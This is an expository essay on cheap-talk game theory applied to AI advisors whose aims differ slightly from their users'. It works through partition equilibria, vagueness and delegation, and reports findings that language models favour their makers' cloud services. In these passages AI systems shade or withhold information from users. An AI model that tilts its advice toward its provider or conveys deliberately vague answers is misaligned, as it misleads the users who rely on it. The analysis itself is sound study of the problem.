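# How much truthful information a slightly misaligned AI advisor will convey

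## Advice from an advisor with its own aims

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, commits nobody to anything and can't be checked by the listener. Most ordinary advice fits that description, such as a broker recommending a stock to a client, who then decides what to make of it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender with better information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can simply say what it knows if the two want exactly the same thing, but if their aims differ slightly, the sender has a reason to shade the message and the receiver has a reason to doubt it. The model can be used to work out how much information still gets through.

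AI systems raise the same problem. People ask language models what to buy or which supplier to use, often on matters they cannot judge, and the company behind the model may gain more from one answer than from another. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal rival. The user is better off with the cheaper product, but the company may earn more if the model recommends the sponsored one.

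### The advice game

Suppose a firm asks an AI system what share of a project's budget should go to cloud computing. The right share is a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on workloads and prices that the system can assess but the firm cannot. The system's maker sells cloud computing. The firm will read the answer and choose the share itself.

Here the AI system is the advisor (many papers write "sender" or "expert") and the firm is the user ("receiver", "decision maker" or "principal"). The right share is the state, the advisor's answer is the message, and the share the firm sets is the action. The bias, b, is the distance between the action the advisor prefers and the action that is best for the user in the same state, so a bias of zero means perfect alignment.

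In the simplest version, the uniform-quadratic model, all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the state is s and the action is a, the user's payoff is −(a − s)² and the advisor's is −(a − s − b)². The user does best when a = s and the advisor does best when a = s + b, and large misses hurt both much more than small ones.

If b = 0.1 and the right share is 0.30, the advisor would like the firm to spend 0.40. It would still rather see 0.30 than 0.60, and a budget of 0.90 would be nearly as bad for the advisor (a penalty of 0.25) as for the firm (0.36). The advisor wants more cloud spending when more is right and less when less is right, but always 0.1 more than the firm would choose, unlike a salesman who wants the biggest possible order whatever the customer needs.

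The advisor learns the state and picks a message, then the user reads the message and acts. The user knows b and how likely each state is. Neither payoff formula includes the message, which is what "cheap talk" means mathematically.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this tilt in real systems in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*. They gave 13 language models 20 kinds of programming task that could be done with any of several companies' services, and counted how often each model's code used the services of its own maker or a close partner. To correct for popularity, they subtracted the rate at which three models without any such tie chose the same services. Six of the ten affiliated models significantly favoured their own side when they wrote code in one go, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models built a ten-file project step by step, the largest lean was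 39.2 points. The correction matters because *The Invisible Hand* (2025) had already reported that seven models mostly picked Google and Amazon services unasked, and that pattern alone does not show that a model favours its maker.

Catal and colleagues decline to infer intent from their results. The models they studied also wrote the code themselves, so the bias was in their actions rather than in a message about some fact. The results make a biased cloud advisor plausible, but the study did not test the advice game.

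### What a message means

An advisor may have reason to tell the truth even when lying carries no direct penalty, because a misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the advisor too. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that doubting this rests on a verbal confusion, since words that do not affect payoffs directly can still affect them by changing what the listener does.

Their example is Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco, a firm that thinks the two equally likely, must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. High-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other; low-ability Sally gets 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one. Sally states her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her, because she would lose if Rayco gave her the wrong job. If the demanding job paid so well that even low-ability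 Sally would get 2 from it, she would claim high ability either way. Rayco knows this, so it would learn nothing from her claim.

An equilibrium is a way of speaking and a way of interpreting that are each the best reply to the other. In the first version of Sally's case, it is an equilibrium for Sally to tell the truth and for Rayco to believe her. It is also an equilibrium for Sally to say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco knows the code. In these models, a message means whatever the listener can infer from it given how the speaker behaves, regardless of what the words ordinarily mean.

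There is also always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, where the advisor's words are unrelated to the state and the user ignores them. Neither side gains by departing from it alone, so both can be rational and still behave this way. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless find it absurd when the two sides' interests coincide, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker might want them to believe it.

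If the cloud advisor with b = 0.1 reports exact shares and the firm takes them at face value, the advisor will say 0.40 when the truth is 0.30. A firm that understands this will subtract 0.1. The advisor then does better to add 0.2, the firm does better to subtract 0.2, and the adjustments never settle. The advisor may still be able to say something credible because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without having a precise meaning.

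Suppose the advisor has only two phrases, "a small share" for states below 0.3 and "a large share" for states above. A firm that hears the first spends 0.15, the middle of that range, and a firm that hears the second spends 0.65. When the true state is 0.20, the advisor wants the firm to spend 0.30. The only exaggeration available is "large", which would overshoot that by 0.35, while "small" undershoots it by only 0.15, so the advisor says "small". These strategies form an equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford worked out in 1982 how finely an advisor with a given bias can divide the range.

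A firm that hears "a large share" in this equilibrium correctly believes that the state lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1. The advisor has told it nothing false, but has withheld some of what it knows, so the firm will often spend the wrong amount. In these models, a known bias usually makes advice vague rather than false. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, speaks of "intentional vagueness" and acknowledges that equilibrium does not explain systematic deception. In one of Crawford's cases, according to US regulators, a Merrill Lynch analyst kept a favourable public rating on a collapsing internet stock while disparaging it in private email. Investors who expected such puffery would have discounted it, so explaining why it works requires a separate assumption that some listeners are credulous.

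### Truthful and informative

A message is truthful if its words match the facts and informative if reading it helps the user act better, and it can easily be one without the other.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines truthfulness for a language that has a name for every set of states. A claim that the state is in a certain set is true if it is and a lie if it is not, however the listener reacts. The claim is the whole truth only if the set contains nothing but the actual state. Sobel then shows that an advisor can play every equilibrium of the 1982 model using only true but incomplete claims, such as "between 0.3 and 1". If the equilibrium conveys any information, the advisor can also play it using only lies, by swapping the claims, and a user who knows about the swap will act exactly as before. The number of lies is therefore a poor measure of how much a user learns.

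*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the advisor's place and describes a habit of reporting the state plus the bias, such as 0.40 for 0.30 or 0.65 for 0.55. Every such report is false, but a user who knows the habit can subtract 0.1 and recover the state exactly. By contrast, *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) constructs an example in which an AI consultant says only accurate things and a rational user still gains nothing. The consultant is rewarded for seeming helpful during the conversation, which can favour striking facts over representative ones.

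Sobel calls a message deceptive only if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The equilibria of the 1982 model never require deception, but some other games allow it. Suppose an advisor always says B in state 1, and in state 0 sometimes says A and sometimes B. In state 0, saying B deceives even a user who correctly works out the odds of each state given B, because A would have revealed the state.

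Researchers measure how informative an advisor is in two ways. The first is the user's loss, the expected squared distance between the action taken and the right one. A firm that learns nothing does best to spend 0.5, and its loss is 1/12, about 0.083. If it learns only whether the state is above or below 0.5, its loss falls to 1/48, about 0.021. The second is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the message reduces uncertainty about the state. Learning which half of the range contains the state provides one bit.

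An exact real number would take infinitely many bits to convey, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues cut the range into 20 equal bins and divide the number of bits conveyed by the maximum a message could then convey, log₂ 20 or about 4.3 bits. On their scale, babbling scores 0, and full revelation, where the user acts in every state as if they knew the state, scores 1. For a user who knows the advisor's habits, five ways of answering the cloud question score as follows.

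| What the advisor says when the right share is s | Truthful? | User's loss | Mutual information (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "s" | yes, the whole truth | 0 | 1 |
| "s + 0.1" | no | 0 | 1 |
| "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | yes, but incomplete | 0.031 | 0.20 |
| "somewhere between 0 and 1" | yes, but empty | 0.083 | 0 |
| "0.5", whatever s is | almost never | 0.083 | 0 |

An advisor can convey information without much reducing the firm's loss. If it revealed only whether the state fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bin, it would convey one bit, but the firm would still spend about half its budget and its loss would barely fall from 0.083. The loss also depends on how the firm interprets the message. A credulous firm that takes "s + 0.1" literally overspends by 0.1 and loses about 0.01, even though the message contains everything it needs to work out s.

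### Treating an AI system as the advisor

Immorlica and colleagues argue that it is increasingly useful to treat language models as economic agents, even though it is not obvious that they have aims in the sense the theory needs. An AI consultant has information its user lacks and chooses among possible answers, and training leads it to act as though it were maximizing some implicit preferences, which the user does not control. Their argument doesn't require the consultant to actually have preferences. Applying the advice game in its basic form requires assuming much more, and economists and computer scientists have since relaxed each of these assumptions.

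- The advisor has stable preferences over what the user does. Training may instil them, or they may come from the maker's commercial interest. Immorlica and colleagues do not grant this much: in their framework the system's payoff depends on the state and the conversation, never directly on the action that follows. A maker that trained its model on later purchases would come closer to the 1982 set-up. A fixed habit is not enough either. A model that adds 0.1 to every answer, and would go on doing so however the firm read it, gives everything away once the firm has noticed. The theory is about an advisor whose messages would change if the user began to discount them.
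- The user knows the bias. In the step-by-step tasks of Catal and colleagues, the lean of Amazon's Nova Pro towards Amazon services was 51.0 points with a plain instruction and 10.6 when the prompt listed the alternatives, so a real user might struggle to put one number on b.
- The advisor cannot commit. Commitment is the power to fix a rule of speaking before the state is known and to keep to it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their tests because a language model answers after it has seen the relevant facts, and has no way to bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify.
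- The user draws correct inferences, which means weighing each message by how often the advisor would send it in each state.
- Both sides have settled into an equilibrium. That is not a formality for systems that learn from feedback: Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse a reinforcement-learning advisor with misaligned preferences and find that it reaches no stable outcome.
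- There is one advisor and one question with a single number for an answer, and false words carry no penalty. A firm that could put the same question to a rival's model, or check part of the answer against its own records, would be playing a different game.

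## One advisor with a known bias: the result of 1982

Sobel and Crawford found that a biased advisor can credibly tell the user only which of several intervals contains the state, and that the intervals become fewer and wider as the bias grows. Economists call this a partition equilibrium, and in the uniform-quadratic model it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Suppose the cloud advisor always wants the firm to put 2.5 percentage points more of its budget into cloud computing than is right. This is a bias of 1/40, chosen because it gives round numbers.

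### Why the advisor cannot reveal everything

If the firm took the advisor's exact figures at face value, the advisor would add its bias to them, as in the earlier example with b = 0.1. The same would happen with any code that let the firm work out the exact state, because an advisor in state s could send the message for state s + b, and the firm would spend s + b. Full revelation is therefore not an equilibrium for any bias above zero.

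The same temptation keeps the firm's possible actions a minimum distance apart. Suppose two of the advisor's messages lead the firm to spend a and some larger amount a′. The advisor sends whichever message brings spending closer to s + b, so it chooses a only when s + b is below the midpoint of a and a′. When the firm gets the message for a, it therefore knows that the state is at least b below that midpoint. Since a is the firm's best guess at the state, a must also be at least b below the midpoint, which means a and a′ are at least 2b apart. With b = 1/40, no two actions can be closer than 0.05, so the firm has at most 21 possible actions, whereas full revelation would need infinitely many.

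Each message also has to cover an unbroken interval of states, because as the state rises, the advisor switches from preferring the lower action to preferring the higher one and never switches back.

### Where the boundaries fall

A firm that knows only which interval contains the state does best to spend the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must be indifferent between their midpoints. If the advisor strictly preferred the upper midpoint, it would also prefer that midpoint in states just below the boundary, and would misreport those states.

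Equal intervals fail this test. Their midpoints are equally far from the boundary, but the advisor's ideal action there is b above the boundary, so it would choose the upper message. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows geometrically how much wider the upper interval must be. To restore indifference, the average of the two actions must rise by b. If the lower interval is fixed, the upper action must therefore rise by 2b. Because that action is the midpoint of the upper interval, the interval's upper end must move up by 4b.

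The algebra agrees. If the lower interval runs from r to t and the upper one from t to u, indifference at t requires

t + b = ½ × [(r + t)/2 + (t + u)/2],

which rearranges to

u − t = (t − r) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and N of them must fill the range from 0 to 1:

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

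With b = 1/40, the left side of that condition is 0.6 for four intervals and exactly 1 for five, so the advisor can use at most four. The lowest interval has width (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1, and the others have widths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the boundaries are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| The advisor says the right share is between | The firm spends | Advisor's ideal at the upper boundary | Its distance from this action and from the next |
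| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 and 1 | 0.80 | – | – |

The advisor could say "0.325" instead of one of the four phrases. But the firm can treat any unexpected message as if it were one of the four, and then the advisor gains nothing by sending it.

When the state falls in an interval of width w, the firm spends the midpoint, and its expected squared error is w²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability w, so the firm's expected loss is the sum of w³/12 over the intervals. Here that is (0.001 + 0.008 + 0.027 + 0.064)/12, or about 0.0083, a tenth of its loss with no advice.

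The 1982 theorem extends beyond this example to payoffs that are not quadratic and states that are not equally likely. It holds, roughly, whenever each side has a single best action in every state, both want higher actions in higher states, and the advisor's best action is always the higher of the two. Under these conditions, the number of intervals has a maximum, and there is at least one equilibrium for every number from one up to that maximum. The theorem is correct, but its published proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum.

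### Why low states get finer reports

The advisor in the example reports a low share to within 0.1 but a high share only to within 0.4. It wants the firm to spend more, so the firm has little reason to suspect it of understating the right share. The firm has more reason to doubt a claim that the share is high, because the advisor would like to make that claim too often.

Only the width of the top interval keeps the advisor from exaggerating. When the right share is 0.55, the advisor wants the firm to spend 0.575. If the advisor tells the truth, the firm spends 0.45, which is 0.125 too little for the advisor, whereas claiming the top interval leads the firm to spend 0.80, which is 0.225 too much. If the top interval started at the same place but were narrower, its midpoint would be lower and exaggerating would be more attractive.

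The resulting loss falls mostly on firms that need a lot of cloud computing. The top interval contains 40% of the states but accounts for 64% of the loss. If the advisor's maker sold on-premises servers, and the advisor was therefore biased toward too little cloud spending, the pattern would be reversed, with precise reports at the top of the range and coarse ones at the bottom.

### How much gets through

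Adding up the cubed widths for any b and N gives a formula for the user's loss:

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is what the user would lose with N equal intervals. The rest is the extra loss that arises because the advisor's incentives require unequal intervals. At b = 1/40 the two parts are 0.0052 and 0.0031.

The table uses the largest possible N for each bias. A user who learns nothing has a loss of 1/12, which is the variance of the state, so the share of variance removed is 1 minus 12 times the loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the mutual information for the four smaller biases, using the 20-bin scale on which full revelation scores 1.

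| Bias b | Intervals | User's loss | Share of variance removed | Mutual information (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% | 0 |

The number of intervals is only a rough measure of how good the advice is. As the bias falls, the number rises in whole steps, but the loss changes smoothly because each new interval starts with almost no width. At b = 0.04, for example, the lowest of the four intervals is only 0.01 wide, and the loss is 0.0132, compared with 0.0135 in an equilibrium with three intervals.

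At b = 0.01 the advice conveys only about half of the bits but removes 96% of the variance. This is because squared error gives large mistakes the most weight, and a few bits are enough to rule those out. For example, an advisor that could divide the range into five equal intervals would convey log₂ 5, or 2.3, of the 4.3 bits on the 20-bin scale (54%), and would leave 1/25 of the variance, a reduction of 96%. The seven unequal intervals at b = 0.01 do about as well on both measures. With the missing two bits, the user would know which of four neighbouring bins contains the state, but a firm that already knows the right share to within 0.2 would gain little from that.

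The mutual information score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the range. With 1,000 bins instead of 20, the same seven-interval advice would score only about 0.26, but the firm's loss would not change. The loss is the better guide for a firm that cares about squared error, while mutual information matters more to someone who needs the exact figure.

The last row of the table shows where communication stops. With two intervals, the lower one has width 1/2 − 2b, which shrinks to zero at b = 1/4. For any bias of 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. If an advisor with b = 1/4 learns that the right share is 0, it wants the firm to spend 0.25. The firm spends 0.5 if it ignores the advisor and 0 if it believes the advisor. Both amounts are equally far from 0.25, so the advisor is indifferent between them. In every other state, it prefers that the firm spend 0.5 rather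 than 0. The advisor therefore cannot credibly report that the right share is at the bottom of the range, even though it and the firm agree that spending should rise one for one with the right share.

That threshold holds for a single message. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) let the two sides talk back and forth before the user acts, and found that this improves on a single message for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.35). A conversation can therefore be informative at some biases above 1/4, where a single report cannot.

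### What the bias costs the advisor

The advisor does badly too. The firm's action is right on average in every interval, so the advisor never raises average spending. Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that the advisor's expected loss is the firm's loss plus b². The b² term is the same however much the advisor reveals.

At b = 1/40, the advisor's loss in the four-interval equilibrium is about 0.0090. If the firm knew the state, the advisor would lose only b², or 0.0006, about a fourteenth as much. The advisor would therefore be glad to promise, before learning the state, to tell the whole truth. Once it knew the state, it would want to break that promise. Since the firm can foresee this, the promise is worthless without some way to enforce it.

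### Which equilibrium to expect

The four-interval equilibrium at b = 1/40 is one of several. The advisor and the firm could also settle on three intervals (a loss of 0.0109), two intervals (0.0215), or babbling (0.0833). The table above therefore shows how much a user could learn, but it takes a separate argument to show that the user will learn that much.

The usual argument for the equilibrium with the most intervals is that both sides prefer it before anyone knows the state. The loss formula confirms this. Moving from N intervals to N + 1 reduces the firm's loss exactly when b is below 1/(2N(N + 1)), which is also the condition for N + 1 intervals to be possible. Each additional interval that the incentives allow therefore reduces the firm's loss, and it reduces the advisor's loss by the same amount because the two losses differ only by b². Crawford and Sobel proved a similar ranking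 for other payoffs under an additional regularity condition.

This is a reasonable argument if the two can meet beforehand and agree on how to talk. It is weaker if the advisor already knows the state when it speaks, as in the model. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, say that being best for both sides in advance is "not a compelling" criterion, because the advisor's ranking of the equilibria depends on the state. At b = 1/40, for example, an advisor that knows the right share is 0.475 wants the firm to spend 0.50. The firm will spend 0.50 if it hears only babble, but 0.45 in the four-interval equilibrium.

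Even the firm gains from more intervals only on average over all states, not in each one, because the new boundaries do not simply subdivide the old intervals. With three intervals, the boundaries are at about 0.23 and 0.57, and a firm whose right share is 0.40 will spend exactly that. With four intervals, it will spend 0.45.

Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, raises a more basic objection. Choosing the outcome that is best for everyone is an idea from cooperative game theory, which assumes that the parties can act together, but here they act separately. Game theorists have other ways to choose among equilibria when an informed party sends costly signals, mostly by asking what the listener should infer from a signal that nobody was expected to send. Those methods don't work when messages are free, because any cheap-talk equilibrium can be rewritten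 so that the advisor sends each available message some of the time, so no message is unexpected.

Joseph Farrell tried to get around this in 1993 by assuming that new phrases keep their ordinary meaning. Suppose the advisor says "the right share is above 5/6", which isn't one of the four phrases at b = 1/40. If the firm believed this, it would spend 11/12, or about 0.92. The advisor prefers that to 0.80 exactly when the right share is above 5/6, so the claim would be true whenever the advisor had reason to make it. On Farrell's view, the firm should therefore believe it, and the four-interval equilibrium fails his test. But Chen, Kartik and Sobel point out that in the uniform-quadratic model, every equilibrium fails the test whenever there is more than one, so the test can't help predict which one people will reach.

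Their own test, "no incentive to separate", concerns only the lowest state. An equilibrium fails the test if an advisor in state 0 would gain from being able to prove that the state is 0. Even an advisor who wants more spending can gain by proving that the right share is zero. If the two are babbling at b = 1/40, the firm will spend 0.5, but the advisor in state 0 wants only 0.025 and so would much prefer 0.

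In the uniform-quadratic model, if the advisor gives proof, the firm spends 0, which is b less than the advisor wants. Without proof, the firm spends half the width of the lowest interval, which is worse for the advisor only if that interval is wider than 4b. By the formula for the widths, this happens exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. At b = 1/40, the limit is 0.1. The lowest interval is 1 wide under babbling, 0.45 with two intervals and 0.23 with three, so these equilibria fail. With four intervals it is 0.1 wide, and the advisor gains nothing by giving proof.

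A cheap-talk advisor cannot prove anything, but Chen, Kartik and Sobel point out that a limited ability to prove things would be enough to rule out the equilibria that fail their test. Suppose the cloud advisor could prove that the right share is no higher than its true value, perhaps by listing the workloads that cannot leave the firm's own servers. This would eliminate those equilibria and add no new ones. If the advisor could instead prove that the share is no lower than its true value, everything would be revealed, because an advisor in the highest state would prove it, then one in the next highest, and so on down. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also get the same selection, among equilibria in which higher states bring higher messages, by adding a tiny penalty for lying, or a tiny chance that the advisor is always honest and the user always credulous.

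The test is harder to apply to other cheap-talk games. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the test is specific to the 1982 model and that other games may have no clear lowest state.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) instead examines where the two sides would end up if each kept choosing its best reply to the other. It assumes that both sides respect a shared order of words, so that the advisor never uses a lower word for a higher state and the firm never spends less on hearing a higher word. It shows that this process then leads to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, provided that there are enough words and that only one equilibrium passes the "no incentive to separate" test.

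In one of their examples, b = 0.05 and there are three words, "low", "medium" and "high". Suppose the firm starts by spending 0.5 whatever it hears. The advisor then has no reason to prefer one word to another, and with a natural way of breaking ties it says "low" for states below 0.45 and "high" for states above. The firm's best reply is to spend 0.225 after hearing "low" and 0.725 after "high". If it hears "medium", it infers from the shared order of the words that the state must be at the boundary, so it spends 0.45. This makes "medium" useful, and the advisor starts using it for states between about 0.29 and 0.54. As both keep adjusting, the boundaries settle at 0.13 and 0.47, the same as in the three-interval equilibrium.

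This argument depends heavily on the shared order, which gives unused words a meaning and so eliminates babbling. Assuming such an order is plausible for people or language models that already share a language, but it excludes an advisor that scrambles its words. The result also concerns the end of a process, and a firm that consults an advisor once may act long before any such process ends.

Babbling is still an equilibrium in the original game, and economists who use the model generally have to assume that the parties avoid it. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) explicitly adopts the equilibrium with the most intervals, on the ground that it is best for all the players. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use that equilibrium as an upper limit when they test language models. An advisor that conveys less may be playing a less informative equilibrium, but if it divides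 the range into more intervals than the maximum, its behaviour fits no equilibrium of the model.

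## Very small biases: how fast precision returns, 2000 to 2022

In the 1982 model, full revelation is possible only if the bias is zero. That leaves open whether an almost aligned advisor is almost as useful as an aligned one. Spector (2000) showed in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences* that the most informative equilibrium approaches full revelation as the two sides' preferences come together. *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) established the same for the general version of the model. So a tiny bias causes little loss of information, but precision returns more slowly than one might guess as the bias shrinks.

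### A loss of about b/3

The speed follows from the loss formula of the uniform-quadratic model, if the two sides reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. The number of intervals, N, is then the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1, which is close to 1/√(2b) when b is small. At that value, the first term of the formula, 1/(12N²), is about b/6. The second term, b²(N² − 1)/3, is about b/6 minus b²/3, which is negligible. The loss is therefore about b/3.

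| Bias b | Intervals | User's loss | Typical error (square root of the loss) | Typical error divided by b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.057 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.00033 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 0.000033 | 0.0058 | 58 |

A cloud advisor biased toward spending that is one percentage point too high causes typical errors of nearly six points, so the firm's loss is larger than b², the loss if errors were only as large as the bias. A developer who cut that bias a hundredfold would cut the typical error only tenfold.

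The firm makes these errors because the advice is vague. On average, it still spends the right amount. Each interval is only 4b wider than the one below it, but there are so many intervals that the top one is about √(8b) wide.

### Where the imprecision builds up

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, worked out how vague the advice is in each state. In the uniform-quadratic model, the squared length of the interval that contains state s is about 8bs. This is because the interval above one of length L has length L + 4b, so its squared length is greater by about 8bL, and moving up to it raises the state by about L. The squared length therefore grows by about 8b per unit of the state, from near zero at s = 0. With b = 0.01 and s = 0.42, the formula gives a length of 0.183, which matches the actual length to three decimal places.

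The squared length of an interval, averaged over all states, is 4b. The expected squared error within an interval is one twelfth of its squared length, so the average squared error is again b/3.

Dilmé's main result also covers biases that vary with the state and states that are not equally likely. It is a differential equation for the "coarseness" of communication, the squared interval length divided by the size of the bias. As the state rises, coarseness changes at eight times the difference between the advisor's bias in that state and the user's own bias. The user has a bias because a user who knows only the interval leans towards its more likely end. If high states are more likely than low ones, the user acts above the midpoint, as the advisor wants, so the intervals widen more slowly. For example, if the probability density rises linearly from zero, the squared length is about 4.8bs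 and the loss is about 0.27b.

The equation also shows that better alignment can make communication worse if the advisor pulls towards the middle. Dilmé's example is a central bank that wants investors to stay closer to a long-term target than current conditions alone would justify. The bank is tempted to overstate the state when it is below the target and understate it when it is above, so the intervals widen as the state rises towards the target and narrow again beyond it. Better alignment can't make communication worse if the bias shrinks by the same proportion in every state, or if the advisor always leans the same way, as the cloud advisor does.

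Suppose a new central banker has a smaller bias, but only above the target. The banker is less tempted to understate, so the intervals narrow more slowly and reports about high states become vaguer. Reports about low states don't change. If all states are equally likely, the target is 0.6 and the bias is proportional to the distance from it, halving the bias above the target raises the loss by about 4%. A developer who corrected an AI advisor's bias towards the middle on only one side could raise the loss in the same way.

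*Failure of communication despite close preferences* (Spector, 2002) describes a class of games in which Spector's convergence fails altogether. Dilmé (2023) finds that even in a version of the 1982 model, an arbitrarily small bias can make communication very coarse if payoffs are not smooth and the two sides differ in how they weigh small upward and downward errors.

For instance, suppose the firm minds each point of overspending twice as much as each point of underspending, while the advisor minds both equally. A firm that knows only the interval will spend the amount a third of the way up it. The advisor is indifferent at a boundary only if the upper interval is more than twice as long as the lower one. The top interval therefore covers more than half of all states, however small the bias. The firm and the advisor want almost the same amount in every state, but they disagree about which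 way to err when the firm is unsure. Squared losses avoid this problem because they penalise small errors in both directions equally.

### Letting the advisor decide

Instead of asking for advice, the firm could let the AI system set the budget. The system would choose s + b in every state, and the firm would lose b². At b = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001, compared with 0.0033 for advice.

In this model, delegation beats informative advice at every bias. Advice is informative only if there are at least two intervals. When N is 2 or more, the second term of the loss formula, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², which is the loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it. Delegation also beats deciding without advice, which has a loss of 1/12, when b is below about 0.29. This range includes some biases at which a single message conveys nothing.

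Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, argued that a decision-maker does better to delegate to an informed agent than to communicate with one, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. Dilmé extends the case for delegating when biases are small to a broad range of payoffs.

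Delegation works only if the firm can't overrule the system's decision. If the system chose 0.31, a firm that knew b was 0.01 would infer that the right share was 0.30 and want to use that instead. A system that expected this correction would choose a higher figure, and the two would be back in the advice game.

A firm that can commit to a rule can do slightly better than full delegation. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that for biases up to 1/2 the best rule, even among those that involve chance, is to let the advisor choose any amount up to 1 − b. The advisor hits this cap when the state is between 1 − 2b and 1, and those states average 1 − b. At b = 0.1, the cap lowers the firm's loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087.

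The strong case for delegation on these numbers depends on the firm knowing the bias and on the bias being small every time. Suppose the bias is 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case the system's preferred budget is 0.6 away from the right one. The average loss from delegation is then about 0.0037, more than the loss from advice when the bias is always 0.01. Advice would also become less useful, because the firm would have reason to trust it less. But a firm that draws correct inferences never loses more than 1/12 on average by listening, since it can ignore what it hears. Delegation has no such limit unless the firm restricts what the system may choose. A small average bias is therefore weak grounds for letting an AI system act instead of advise, because squared loss weights rare large conflicts heavily.

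The comparison also treats the advisor's knowledge as fixed. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with authority over the decision learns which action is best for the expert and takes it. If the expert only advises, the decision maker discounts advice based on such information, and in some settings the expert then gathers information that is equally useful to both.

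### Why the advisor would like to be bound

A biased advisor would willingly commit to honesty before learning the state. This commitment would remove a larger share of its loss when the bias is smaller. At b = 0.01, its loss would fall from 0.0034 to 0.0001.

Goltsman and colleagues show that if the advisor could commit to any rule for what to say, no rule would serve it better than telling the truth. Under any rule, a user who interprets the advice correctly will be right on average, so the advisor can never get the average action it wants. Its loss therefore can't fall below b², which is its loss from telling the truth. Dilmé finds that an advisor with a small bias also benefits from a fully informed user under more general payoffs. A provider that fixes its model's behaviour in advance may come closer to this kind of commitment.

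### A short list of possible answers

A small bias may cause no loss if the state can take only a few values. Suppose the right share is always a multiple of 0.1 and the firm believes what the advisor reports. The firm then spends b less than the advisor wants if the advisor tells the truth, and 0.1 − b more than the advisor wants if it claims the next value up. Telling the truth is therefore at least as good for the advisor as long as b is no more than 0.05, half the spacing between the values. Full revelation is then an equilibrium, and the loss is zero.

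The protection ends abruptly. At b = 0.051, an advisor that always gives the same answer for the same share can sort the eleven possible shares into at most four groups. The best grouping is 0, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.6 to 1, and the firm's loss jumps from zero to about 0.011.

Asking for a rounded answer does not provide this protection. If the right share is 0.34 and the bias b is 0.02, the advisor wants the firm to spend 0.36, so when the firm asks for the nearest tenth, it will say 0.4 instead of 0.3.

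The result is different if the firm can only *act* in steps of a tenth, perhaps because it has to buy capacity in blocks. The advisor can then recommend the step closest to s + b. The firm knows that this recommendation is slightly high on average, but as long as b is at most half a step, it does best to comply because the next step down would be further off. The bias then adds about b² to the firm's loss, on top of the unavoidable rounding error, which is roughly what it would add under delegation.

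### Noise and mediators

When both the state and the action can be any number, the user can sometimes learn more if the channel is unreliable. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) studied messages that occasionally go wrong without the user noticing. Their results also hold if messages go missing instead.

When b = 0.1 and the channel is reliable, the advisor can say only whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the firm's loss is 0.0308. If one message in 126 disappears, the advisor stays silent when the state is below 0.04, and otherwise says whether it is below or above 0.32.

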